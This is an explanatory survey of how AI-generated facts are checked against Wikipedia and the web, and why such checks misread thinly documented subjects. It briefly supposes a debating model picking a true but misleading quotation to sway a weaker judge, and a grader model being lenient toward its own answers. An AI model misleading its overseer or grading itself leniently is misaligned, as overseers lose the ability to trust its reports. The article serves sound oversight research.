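# Checking AI against sources, and how it fails where the world is poorly documented

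## How checking against sources works, and what it assumes

Source-based oversight means judging an AI system's output by comparing it with outside documents, such as encyclopedias, news archives, scientific literature or the live web. If a language model writes a biography, a checker looks up whether its dates, prizes and employers appear in a source readers would trust. Developers use such checks to measure how often their models get facts wrong, and researchers use them to compare models.

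Checking a model's answers against outside sources helps because no overseer knows everything a strong model can write about. A person who can judge an answer about local football may be unable to judge one about a Kenyan bank's bonds, and a second model is of limited help if it is weaker than the first. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that such a procedure must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Documents are an easy way to provide this kind of oversight. Someone who has never heard of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini can still read a page that dates it to between 1627 and 1600 BCE. But the overseer then depends on what the documents cover,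 and when they leave something out, the gap can look just like a mistake by the model.

### Three families of method

Retrieval checks compare an answer with passages from a chosen collection, the evidence store. Much current practice descends from *FACTSCORE*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who asked models for short biographies, broke each one into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each) and computed the share that English Wikipedia supported. By design, they checked whether a source that readers trust supported each fact, not whether the fact was true. The paper states its assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet those conditions reasonably well. *LLMpedia*, by Saeed and Razniewski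 (2026), recounts how one successor, SAFE, extended the search to Google, and another, VeriScore, replaced the two labels with three to separate claims the evidence contradicts from claims it does not address.

A web-connected grader is a language model that searches the web to score another model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one in which a model called o3 lists the factual claims in a response. Other instances of o3 receive the claims in batches of ten, along with the original question and the full response. They look up the claims with a browsing tool and mark each one true, false or unsure. Their evidence is whatever the web returns that day, a far larger source than Wikipedia but one that nobody has vetted.

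Debate puts two models on opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes the hope that the debaters will narrow a hard question down to a disagreement small enough for a limited judge to settle. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) contrasts debate with showing the judge an answer alone, since an opponent has a reason to bring up what the answer's author would leave out. In the variant used for source-based oversight, the debaters quote from a text that only they can read, and software confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the source. This stops a debater from inventing evidence, but a debater can still choose a true sentence that gives the wrong impression.

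### One claim, from answer to verdict

Retrieval checks and web-connected graders follow much the same steps. Debate also includes these steps, but the debaters do the searching and selecting.

Suppose a model writes that the company Acme makes bicycles, employs 400 people and has a founder born in France. The checker first splits this into three claims, because a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences were mixed in this way. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "she was born there" would have to name the founder and the country. Splitting can leave out some claims. For example, Saeed and Razniewski's system extracts at most ten claims from an article, however long it is.

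Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) constructed the claim about the founder in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* so that no single passage would settle it. A checker needs to find that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Embedding search turns the query and the passages into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the query's, which can catch a paraphrase. Many systems combine the two, but a single query may well miss the passage about Alder, because the only significant word it shares with the claim is the name of the country. A system that can search again might use the other two passages to search for the country Alder is in.

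The next step is to select passages, because the judge can read only a limited amount of text. Pavlíček and colleagues let each search return up to 40 candidate passages and pass on at most eight, with a limit of 16,000 characters. Their system repeats the selection whenever new passages arrive, so a later passage can replace an earlier one that the argument depended on.

Finally, the judge, a person or a model, reads the claim with the selected passages and returns a verdict: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. Given all three passages, the right verdict on Acme's founder is "supported", but without the one about Alder it is "not enough evidence", even though the claim is true. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) stress in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that the label describes a claim together with a particular set of evidence, never the claim alone.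 Reading it as a description of the claim alone causes many problems.

### Where the check can break

Suppose a checker returns "not enough evidence" for the claim that Acme's founder, Mira, was born in France, even though she was. That verdict could have three quite different causes.

Perhaps the evidence does not exist, because nobody ever published where Mira was born. Whether evidence counts as nonexistent depends on the evidence store. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes facts that no source records from facts that automated tools cannot reach, such as those in printed documents with no digital copy or on web pages to which nothing links. An archivist can settle the question with a birth register in a town hall, but a program that searches Wikipedia cannot use that register.

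Or the evidence is in the store and the search missed it, as it easily could with the passage about Alder.

The judge, a language model, can also have the evidence it needs and misuse it. In an example from Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity, and the search returned a sentence stating that the holiday honors exactly that. The judge wrote that this sentence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a safety rule in the program changed it to "not enough information", which made the judge's error look like a lack of evidence.

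Judges also tend to find support that is not there. A passage can be about the right subject and use most of the claim's words without showing whether the claim is true. Qiu and colleagues trained verification models on easy examples of insufficient evidence, such as empty fields or passages on unrelated topics. Those models mostly labeled claims "supported" when the passages were closely related but did not settle the claim.

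An accuracy score combines these failures, even though they need different remedies. If the judge misread the decisive passage, a second search costs money and won't correct the error. If the search never returned the passage, a better judge won't help. If nobody has written the passage, improving the search or the judge won't help, and the honest options are to find another kind of evidence or to abstain.

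### Subjects that documents serve badly

Some subjects have few sources. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts thinly recorded knowledge by language, culture, specialist field and time. Its examples include African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi, holidays in regions with little presence online, the procedural rules of lower courts, and the history of places whose archives were digitized late. The paper covers what models fail to learn from their training text. But a checker relies on much the same written record as the model, so checking against sources is likely to be weakest on the subjects where models most need it.

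A subject can also have plenty of sources that disagree. Min and colleagues found a small example on Wikipedia, where a table correctly credited the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala with one award for the film *Kick*, but the running text credited him with several. A checker that relies on the running text will support a false claim and cite a source for it. Larger disputes may have no agreed answer. A system can report this if it has a "conflicting evidence" label. Otherwise it has to pick a verdict, and may simply follow the pages that its search ranked highest.

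Some subjects have no sources yet. Badhe and colleagues call events after a model's training cutoff the "New Tail". Live web access lets a check cover more recent events, but not the very newest, because somebody still has to report the event and a search engine still has to index the report. As reports appear, a true claim goes from having no support to having plenty, so the same check can return different verdicts on Monday and on Friday, each correct given the evidence available that day.

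### What it means to find nothing

An overseer has to decide how to treat a claim that the source doesn't mention. Database theory offers two conventions, which Razniewski and colleagues illustrate with a table of facts about Marie Curie. The closed-world assumption treats anything missing from the table as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The table lists Curie as a citizen of Poland and has no entry for Australia, so the closed-world answer to whether she was Australian is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". "No" is correct, but the table also omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the closed-world assumption would wrongly imply that she never won it. The open-world assumption avoids this error, but it can never give "no" as an answer.

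The closed-world convention is reasonable only when the records are complete for the question at hand, which is why it suits a payroll database but not the web. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) make this condition precise with a question about a conference: did any paper, in any track, have "calibrated retrieval" in its title? Suppose a model is given a list of titles without the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top twenty results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. If it is the complete index of the main track, the answer is still unknown, because the question covered every track. The titles can be identical in all three cases. The language models they tested often treated partial lists as complete, especially when only the type of source hinted that the list was partial.

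Complete records are rare, though, and a strict rule would throw away a lot of useful information. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses probability to argue that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false. If a bear's visit would make tracks in the snow more likely, then looking and finding no tracks must lower the probability of a bear. This argument requires that you have looked and that you take into account what else you know. If a friend at the cabin covers up every track, you learn nothing from clean snow. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly concluded that the textbook fallacies of this type are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

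How much a failed search counts against a claim depends on how likely the evidence was to turn up if the claim were true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg uses the word "coverage" for the assurance that if something were true, one would have heard about it by now. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, applies the idea to expert opinion and shows its limits. A reader of the news can assume that a reversal in the broad findings of climate science would have made headlines, but not that a new date for the Santorini eruption would have, because it is too minor to be widely reported. Goldberg treats coverage as an assurance that a person has or lacks, but for a checking system it is more useful to define it as the probability that the checker finds support for a true claim.

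### The arithmetic of coverage

Three quantities are enough. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before anyone checks it, and let *c* be the coverage. Let *f* be the false support rate, the probability that the checker finds apparent support for a claim that is false. (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a similar quantity, how often a check passes a false claim, as one of two error rates that anyone applying its method must supply. The other is how often the human carries out the check incorrectly.) Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a claim is true after the checker has found no support:

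P(true, given no support found) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

In a hypothetical example, 800 of 1,000 claims are true, so *p* = 0.8, and a careful checker has *f* = 0.02.

Suppose the claims concern famous people and coverage is 0.95. The checker finds support for 760 of the true claims and misses 40. It wrongly supports 4 of the 200 false claims and finds no support for the other 196. Of the 236 unsupported claims, 40 are true, so finding no support lowers the overseer's confidence in a claim from 80% to about 17%, which is a strong result.

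Now suppose the claims concern obscure people and coverage is 0.3. The checker finds support for 240 true claims and misses 560. The false claims divide as before. Of the 756 claims now without support, 560 are true. Finding no support therefore lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 0.80 to about 0.74, so it gives the overseer almost no information.

Counting unsupported claims as errors makes the problem worse. The measured error rate is then about 24% for the famous people and 76% for the obscure ones, though the model was wrong exactly 20% of the time in both cases. It can also reverse comparisons between models. A model with a true error rate of 10%, tested at coverage 0.3, gets a measured rate of 73%, while one with a true error rate of 40%, tested at coverage 0.95, gets 42%.

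Researchers have counted this way. When Min and colleagues examined claims that their annotators had marked "not supported", some had that label because neither the page on the actress Julia Faye nor the page on *Cleopatra* mentioned the other. That is Goldberg's reasoning, and for a screen credit it is fairly safe. But they put a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity in the same category because his page did not mention it, and plenty of actors give to charity without an encyclopedia recording it. A third label for insufficient evidence keeps such cases out of the error count, but doesn't settle what to believe about them. Saeed and Razniewski found that such cases far outnumber outright refutations.

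Finding support has its own formula:

P(true, given support found) = *pc* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

At coverage 0.3 and a false support rate of 0.02, the checker supports 240 true claims and 4 false ones, so a supported claim is true with probability 0.98. Low coverage alone does little to make positive verdicts less reliable. But suppose the thin record also raises the false support rate to 0.15, perhaps because the only pages the checker can find are about someone with a similar name. It then supports 30 false claims along with the 240 true ones, and the probability that a supported claim is true drops to 0.89.

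| Coverage *c* | False support rate *f* | Probability true if support found | Probability true if none found | Error rate if unsupported counts as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 24% |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 76% |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 73% |

The checker is worse in the last row than in the second, but the measured error rate is lower. A developer who watched only that rate would see an improvement.

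Coverage is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the evidence is in the store, that the search retrieves it, and that the judge recognizes it. If two of them are 0.95 and the other is about a third, coverage is about 0.3 whichever one is low. The formulas work equally well in every case, so an overseer can't use them to identify what to repair.

In principle, one could correct for this. If *s* is the share of claims for which the checker found support, the share that is true equals (*s* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). For the obscure people *s* is 0.244, and with coverage *c* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.02 the formula gives the correct 80%. If we instead guessed that coverage was 0.4, it would give 59%, and a guess of 0.25 would give 97%. The correction therefore needs an accurate figure for coverage, and the only direct way to get one is to test the checker on claims already known to be true about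 equally obscure subjects. Such claims are hard to collect because these subjects are poorly documented, which is also why coverage is low.

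## Scoring descriptions of obscure people and places against Wikipedia

A model's biography of a minor politician may score low because the model has little information about him or because Wikipedia does. Studies of obscure people and places rarely have a set of claims already known to be true that could distinguish the two causes. But since 2023, several groups have scored the same model text against different evidence, which gives a rough estimate of how much of a low score comes from the checker.

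### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues built FActScore around 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They sorted candidates into five levels of fame and four world regions, then drew evenly from the 20 groups so that obscure people counted as much as famous ones. They prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, split the answers into atomic facts, and freelancers corrected the splits. Other freelancers with fact-checking experience compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.

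A model's FActScore is the average share of facts in each biography it writes that Wikipedia supports. The score excludes refusals, so a model can raise it by declining to write about difficult subjects. ChatGPT declined 14% of the time and scored 58% on the rest.

A claim counts as "not supported" if it is contradicted by Wikipedia or missing from it, so a model can lose points because a page is thin. This matters most for obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the rarest. To check whether gaps in Wikipedia explained the low scores, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare and very rare people. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that appears in Google Books but not in Wikipedia.

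If a tenth of the unsupported claims were true, ChatGPT's score for the rarest people should have been at most 24%, instead of 16%. Thirty claims are too few to rule out that around a quarter were true, but even then the score would be below 40%. So most of the drop in ChatGPT's score came from false claims rather than gaps in Wikipedia, provided that the claims nobody could find on the web were false.

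Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also wrote a program that fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and has a language model judge whether each fact is true. One such model rated 75% of ChatGPT's facts as true, while people had rated 58% as true. When a fact also had to pass a second, statistical test, the estimate fell to 59%. This matches the human score only on average, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, and the same combination scored the search-based system Perplexity AI ten points too low. Part of the error remains even when no evidence is missing. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) checked a generated text against itself, so that every fact was supported by construction, and the score still did not always reach 100%.

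Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) kept the splitting into claims but replaced the encyclopedia with web search. In the version that Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) adapted for *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, a language model writes Google queries for each claim and decides from the results whether the claim is correct. This lets a checker handle subjects that have no Wikipedia page, but it helps less when the search finds nothing about a claim. In Saeed and Razniewski's history, VeriScore's third label came later, so SAFE still groups claims for which it finds nothing with claims that its results contradict.

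Stronger models have replaced the ones these two methods tested, but the procedure is still in use. OpenAI tests its models with FActScore's prompts, and later researchers have rerun FActScore's steps in other languages and on other subjects.

### The same text against a smaller encyclopedia

English has by far the largest Wikipedia. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested how a FActScore changes when the checker uses a smaller one. The researchers took 157 people whose biographies Min and colleagues' annotators had already scored, translated the articles about them from eight other Wikipedias into English, and checked the same biographies against each set of articles. Because the biographies stayed the same, changes in the score could not come from changes in the model's knowledge.

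The error was close to zero with the English Wikipedia, larger with the French, Spanish and German ones, and larger still with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. It shrank roughly linearly as articles got longer. Even among the people with the longest articles in each language, Korean articles averaged about 1,500 words, while English articles on the same people averaged about 5,100. Swahili articles averaged under 900.

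When the checker could pool all the non-English articles on a person, or just the European ones, the error returned to nearly zero. Pooling the Asian ones brought it down to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Shafayat and colleagues concede that pooling doesn't help with someone who has only one short article in one language, which is the usual situation for a local politician.

Vu and colleagues had people repeat the check on the open web, which comes closer to measuring coverage directly. They chose Spanish, Arabic and Bengali to represent languages with a lot of digital text, a moderate amount and little. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro wrote biographies in each language. Native speakers then checked the facts about 32 people per language, some famous worldwide, some known only in their own country and some hardly known at all. They judged each fact against the local Wikipedia, the English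 Wikipedia and the whole internet, and the researchers treated the internet verdict as the truth.

When a person checked the facts in GPT-4's Bengali biographies, the Bengali Wikipedia page supported 61% of them and the internet supported 97.5%. An overseer with only the Bengali page would have reported a 39% error rate for a model that was wrong about 2.5% of the time. For Spanish biographies, Wikipedia supported 88% of the facts and the internet supported 97%.

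These results also help to separate missing evidence from a bad search or judge. An automatic checker, with Gemini Pro as judge and eight passages from the local page, supported 53% of the Bengali facts, about 44 points too few. A careful human reader with the same page was still 36 points short, so only about 8 points were lost to the search or judge, and a fuller encyclopedia would help most. In Spanish the automatic checker supported 73%, about 24 points too few. Only 9 points were lost to the page and about 16 to the search or judge, so improving the search or judge would help most. Giving the judge twenty passages instead of eight recovered the 8 points in Bengali but less than a third of the 16 in Spanish.

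Web search fixed much more. The table uses Gemini Pro's biographies because they contain more false claims than GPT-4's and so better show what happens to such claims. The rates are calculated from the counts of right and wrong verdicts that Vu and colleagues report.

| Language | Evidence | Coverage | False support rate | True if support found | True if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Wikipedia page | 0.73 | 0.18 | 95% | 62% |
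| Spanish | Google search | 0.89 | 0.45 | 91% | 49% |
| Arabic | Wikipedia page | 0.75 | 0.15 | 92% | 41% |
| Arabic | Google search | 0.88 | 0.37 | 84% | 31% |
| Bengali | Wikipedia page | 0.53 | 0.03 | 99% | 69% |
| Bengali | Google search | 0.88 | 0.19 | 96% | 40% |

In Bengali, a claim with no support on the Wikipedia page was still more likely true than false. Google search brought coverage to nearly the same level in all three languages, which suggests that the evidence existed but was missing from Wikipedia. But the false support rate also rose, and in Spanish the checker with Google found apparent support for almost half of the false claims. Vu and colleagues emphasize accuracy, which rose in all three languages (from 61% to 87% in Bengali), but most of the claims were true, so accuracy mainly reflects how often a checker approves true claims. Someone who mainly wants to catch false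 claims might reasonably prefer the Wikipedia check in Spanish, even though it also flags a quarter of the true ones.

Gemini Pro was checking its own biographies, which could have made its ratings lenient, but GPT-4's biographies show the same rise. Checking against the internet is also imperfect, because a true fact that appears nowhere online counts as false.

Vu and colleagues also tried adding unverified background text written by GPT-4 to the evidence. On GPT-4's own Spanish biographies, this method was 92% accurate, the best result of any automatic method in that language, but it marked about four in five of the false claims as supported. A model that writes the evidence for its own biography tends to repeat its mistakes, and missing false claims barely lowers accuracy when only 3% of the claims are false.

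As a judge, GPT-4 often marked facts as supported when the Wikipedia page did not support them, though many of those facts were true. It was filling gaps in Wikipedia with its own knowledge. This can improve the verdicts, but the overseer is then relying on the model instead of a source.

### Rivers, disasters and cars

Biographies are an unusually convenient subject for this method. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They ranked everything in each class by views of its English Wikipedia page in 2024, then divided the ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the views. The head for rivers contains only 81 of some 41,000 river pages, including those for the Yangtze and the Rio Grande. The tails include the Pequonnock River, the 2010 Salang avalanches and the Moskvitch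 402.

GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, described each one in English and, where a Chinese Wikipedia page existed, in Chinese. Small models also did the checking. In the basic version they used only the subject's own Wikipedia page. In a second version they could also use the top ten results of a Wikipedia search. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Subject | English, own page | English, with search | Chinese, own page | Chinese, with search |
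|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, head | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Rivers, tail | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Disasters, head | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Disasters, tail | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Cars, head | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Cars, tail | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The small models' scores fell further. Llama's English score for rivers fell from 0.58 in the head to 0.25 in the tail, and its Chinese score from 0.39 to 0.15.

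Some of the claims marked unsupported certainly reflect thin evidence rather than the model's ignorance. GPT-5 wrote that a storm named Edouard brought heavy rainfall and localized flooding. The checker found no support for either claim on the storm's own page, but found support on other Wikipedia pages. The sample is also better documented than obscure subjects in general, because Braslavski and colleagues left out very short pages and pages that Wikipedia's editors had marked as incomplete, which had too little text to check against.

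If missing evidence explained the low tail scores, adding evidence should raise them. It raised them by one to five points for Llama and Qwen in English. GPT-5's tail scores rose three points on rivers but fell one point on disasters and four on cars. The gap between head and tail shrank to little more than half its size (from 24 points to 13 for rivers), mostly because head scores fell.

Adding pages cannot remove support that a claim already had, so if the added pages change a verdict from supported to unsupported, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The likely cause is that the judge sees only five paragraphs per claim, and paragraphs from the extra pages compete for those places. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that the ranking of passages works especially badly in Chinese, where search cut GPT-5's score for obscure disasters from 0.39 to 0.15. Someone who saw only the lower score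 would think that GPT-5 knew almost nothing about these disasters.

So the richer evidence mostly reveals faults in the search and the judge, and it can't measure the models' knowledge. In a narrower test that works better, Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths given in the English answers with those in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. The comparison includes only rivers with a recorded length, so a missing record can't count as an error, and no judge has to interpret a passage.

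The small models clearly know much less about obscure rivers. Llama's average error rose from 7% of the river's length in the head to 63% in the tail, and Qwen's rose from 3% to 80%. GPT-5's average error was 10% in the head, 4% in the torso and 17% in the tail, a much milder and less steady decline in accuracy. Thin evidence may therefore explain more of GPT-5's fall than of Llama's, but it is hard to say how much more.

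GPT-5 may do worse on other facts, because length is one of the first things anyone records about a river. It gave a usable length for only 420 obscure rivers, compared with about 500 for each small model, and may have left out the ones it did not know. Even this test depends on its source, since Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long and Wikipedia listed it as 156.

The low Chinese scores are harder to interpret. Braslavski and colleagues translated Min and colleagues' biographical facts and the supporting pages into Chinese, then ran their checker on them. The checker scored the facts at 53.9%, while people had scored the originals at 61.7%. Checking in Chinese can therefore lower a score by about 8 points even when the facts and evidence are the same. GPT-5's overall scores were 17 to 26 points lower in Chinese than in English, so an 8-point loss would explain roughly a third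 to a half of the difference. Shorter Chinese pages and weaker Chinese answers presumably account for the rest.

### When silence is never refutation

Saeed and Razniewski's LLMpedia project, from March 2026, does not count a claim as an error just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Its judge, the small OpenAI model gpt-4.1-nano, may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the claim is that a school opened in 1920, a page that dates the opening to 1850 refutes it, but a page that only places the school in Paris leads to the verdict "insufficient". The judge's instructions include worked examples like these. A program then checks the judge's explanations and changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the verdict rests on a phrase such as "does not mention". This happened to 2.3% of the refutations.

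The test used encyclopedia articles that gpt-5-mini wrote from memory. The model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects linked from it, and continued this way until it had about a million articles. Wikipedia had pages for 567 of the subjects in a random sample of 1,000. For those subjects, the judge found that 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. FActScore has only two labels and would have counted both refuted claims and those with insufficient evidence as errors, giving an error rate of about 32%.

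The judge left more claims undecided the farther an article was from Bush. One link away, 94% of claims were supported and 4% had insufficient evidence. Six links away, the figures were 56% and 43%. The judge never refuted more than 2% of claims. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about remote subjects, and that the evidence does not cover what the model has learned.

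This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support, because the rule makes some falsehoods almost impossible to refute. A wrong founding date for a school is easy to refute, since most pages about schools give the date. But if a model invents a regional prize for a minor novelist, no page will state that she never won it, so the claim is labeled "insufficient", along with true claims that nobody wrote down. The less a page contains, the more inventions go unrefuted. We would therefore expect a low refutation rate for obscure subjects both from a knowledgeable model and from one that makes things up.

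The verdicts therefore show only that the error rate is between 1.2% and about 32%, and earlier results don't narrow it much. Min and colleagues could confirm only a tenth of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about rare people. In Vu and colleagues' Bengali test, more than nine in ten of GPT-4's unsupported facts were true. The share of unsupported facts that are true depends on how good the model is and how much the encyclopedia covers, so nobody can apply one study's share to another.

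The judge may also have labeled some false claims "supported". A human annotator disagreed with 4 of 33 "supported" verdicts that relied on Wikipedia. If that rate held for the whole sample, about 8% of all claims would be wrongly labeled "supported". If a quarter of those were false, the refuted share would rise from 1.2% to over 3%.

The rule also leaves many claims without a verdict. Wikipedia had no page for 433 of the 1,000 subjects. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 approved websites for these missing subjects and found usable evidence on 311 of them. The judge could decide 58% of the claims about those 311. If every article contributes a similar number of claims, about 42% of all claims in the sample remain undecided after both searches. Even for 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia subjects, Wikipedia didn't have enough evidence to decide 13% of the claims.

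### Pages that exist but stay unfound

Some "insufficient" verdicts occur because the search did not return a page that exists. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) measured this for embedding search in *With Argus Eyes*. They drew random subjects with English Wikipedia pages and used Wikidata to find things related to each. For a particular St. Martin's Church, one of these might be Romanesque architecture. They then used the opening paragraph about Romanesque architecture as the query, and the search had to rank the church in the top 50 of 800 candidates. None of the other candidates had a direct link to the query. Contriever, a standard search model, succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for picking 50 candidates at random.

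The search kept missing the same subjects across many queries. Taghavi and colleagues call these subjects blind spots, and could predict fairly well which ones they would be from their embeddings alone, before running any search. Their main results do not compare famous subjects with obscure ones, so they don't show that rarity causes blind spots. But a random draw from Wikipedia consists mostly of subjects that few people look up, as the river pages show, so the low average mostly reflects obscure subjects.

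FActScore's program has an easier task because it looks up the person's own page by name. This avoids the blind spot but misses facts recorded on other pages. In Min and colleagues' data, an annotator marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul* as unsupported. Arbore's page did not mention it, but the page on *Românul* listed him among the staff. To find that sentence, a checker has to get from a person to something related to him, much like the task that Contriever usually failed.

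Shared names can also cause scoring errors. Braslavski and colleagues counted eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia and found that shared names are more common among more obscure subjects. A search by name can return a page about the wrong river, and a judge may then find support there for a false claim.

Taghavi and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, predicts which names in a document the search is likely to miss and adds a short description of each before anyone searches. Across eight search models, this raised a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality for the top five results by an average of 3.4 points. ARGUS takes the descriptions from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't help with subjects that have no article.

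## OpenAI's grading model with web access

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used graders with web access to report how often the model got facts wrong. It did the same a year later for GPT-5.6.

### How the graders work

OpenAI used two graders for GPT-5. The first marked major and minor errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI published neither this grader's instructions nor the name of its model. The second was the o3 pipeline, in which one instance of o3 lists an answer's claims and others check them. OpenAI ran it on FActScore's biography prompts and on LongFact, a set of machine-written questions asking for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. OpenAI published the pipeline's instructions in full, so we can see how it is meant to treat a thinly documented subject.

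The instance that lists the claims has to write each one as a self-contained sentence, list repeated claims once and ignore fiction. It also leaves out claims irrelevant to the prompt, but a claim counts as relevant even if its subject is only "related to" something in the prompt. The instances that check the claims may run up to three web searches per claim. They return web addresses and excerpts with every verdict, and to mark a claim false they must explain how the evidence contradicts both the claim and the original response. If the claim is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive, they should answer "unsure".

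OpenAI added a rule that, for models tested without web access, the grader ignores any statement that no reliable information about someone is available online, even if the statement is false. The rule does not apply to models that can browse, so the grader can mark such a statement false if its own searches find something, even if the model made it honestly.

OpenAI published these results for real conversations, with browsing switched on:

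| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

On the public prompts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. o3 also graded the answers, including its own, and any leniency toward its own would make the gap look smaller than it is.

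If a model and its grader both browse the web, the grader may find the same page the model copied a mistake from and accept it as support. On a popular subject, other pages will probably contradict the mistake, but for a small company or a village there may be only one page.

### What 75% agreement shows

To validate the grader for real conversations, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. OpenAI reports no such test for the o3 pipeline.

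Raw agreement of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were wrong. Two raters who each flagged one claim in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the published error rates. If most of the 25% of claims in dispute were errors that only the grader flagged, as OpenAI's account suggests, those flags alone covered more than 12.5% of the sample. In the published results, all the grader's flags together covered at most 12.9% of any model's claims. So the validation sample probably contained more errors than ordinary conversations do, or the human raters used different labels. OpenAI does not give the sample's size, subjects or languages.

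The inspection is still decent evidence that the grader works where sources exist. People get tired and skip searches, so a model with web access quite plausibly catches errors they miss.

The validation shows very little for poorly documented subjects. Suppose a model invents a former post for a district official, and neither the grader nor the human rater can find anything about it. If both accept the claim, they count as agreeing, and OpenAI reports inspecting only disagreements. The same happens if both reject a true claim. If only one rejects the invented post, the person inspecting the disagreement has no evidence to settle it. Agreement between two checkers measures accuracy only if they don't lack the same information, and here both depend largely on what people have put online.

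### How "unsure" counts

OpenAI's instructions for the o3 pipeline allow the verdict "unsure", but OpenAI does not state how it counted these verdicts in its account of the results. It reports error rates per claim, "following FActScore and LongFact", and FActScore counts every unsupported claim as an error, which would suggest that "unsure" claims count as errors too. However, the instructions reserve "false" for claims that are contradicted, which suggests that "unsure" claims do not count as errors.

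How "unsure" verdicts are counted hardly matters if there are few of them, but it could decide the result for obscure subjects. If the grader marked 60 of 100 claims true, 4 false and 36 unsure, the error rate would be 40% with "unsure" counted as an error, 4% with it counted as correct, and about 6% with those claims left out. Publishing the share of "unsure" verdicts would remove most of the problem, but OpenAI did not publish it.

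It also did not break down these error rates by language or region. The error rate, or the share of undecided claims, could therefore be much higher in Bengali or on Kenyan companies than the average across ChatGPT conversations.

### The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* update (August 2026) again uses a grading model with web access, on three sets of difficult prompts. The sets cover fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets, while Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% fewer on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that the underlying error rates do not describe ordinary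 use, because it chose prompts on which models were likely to fail.

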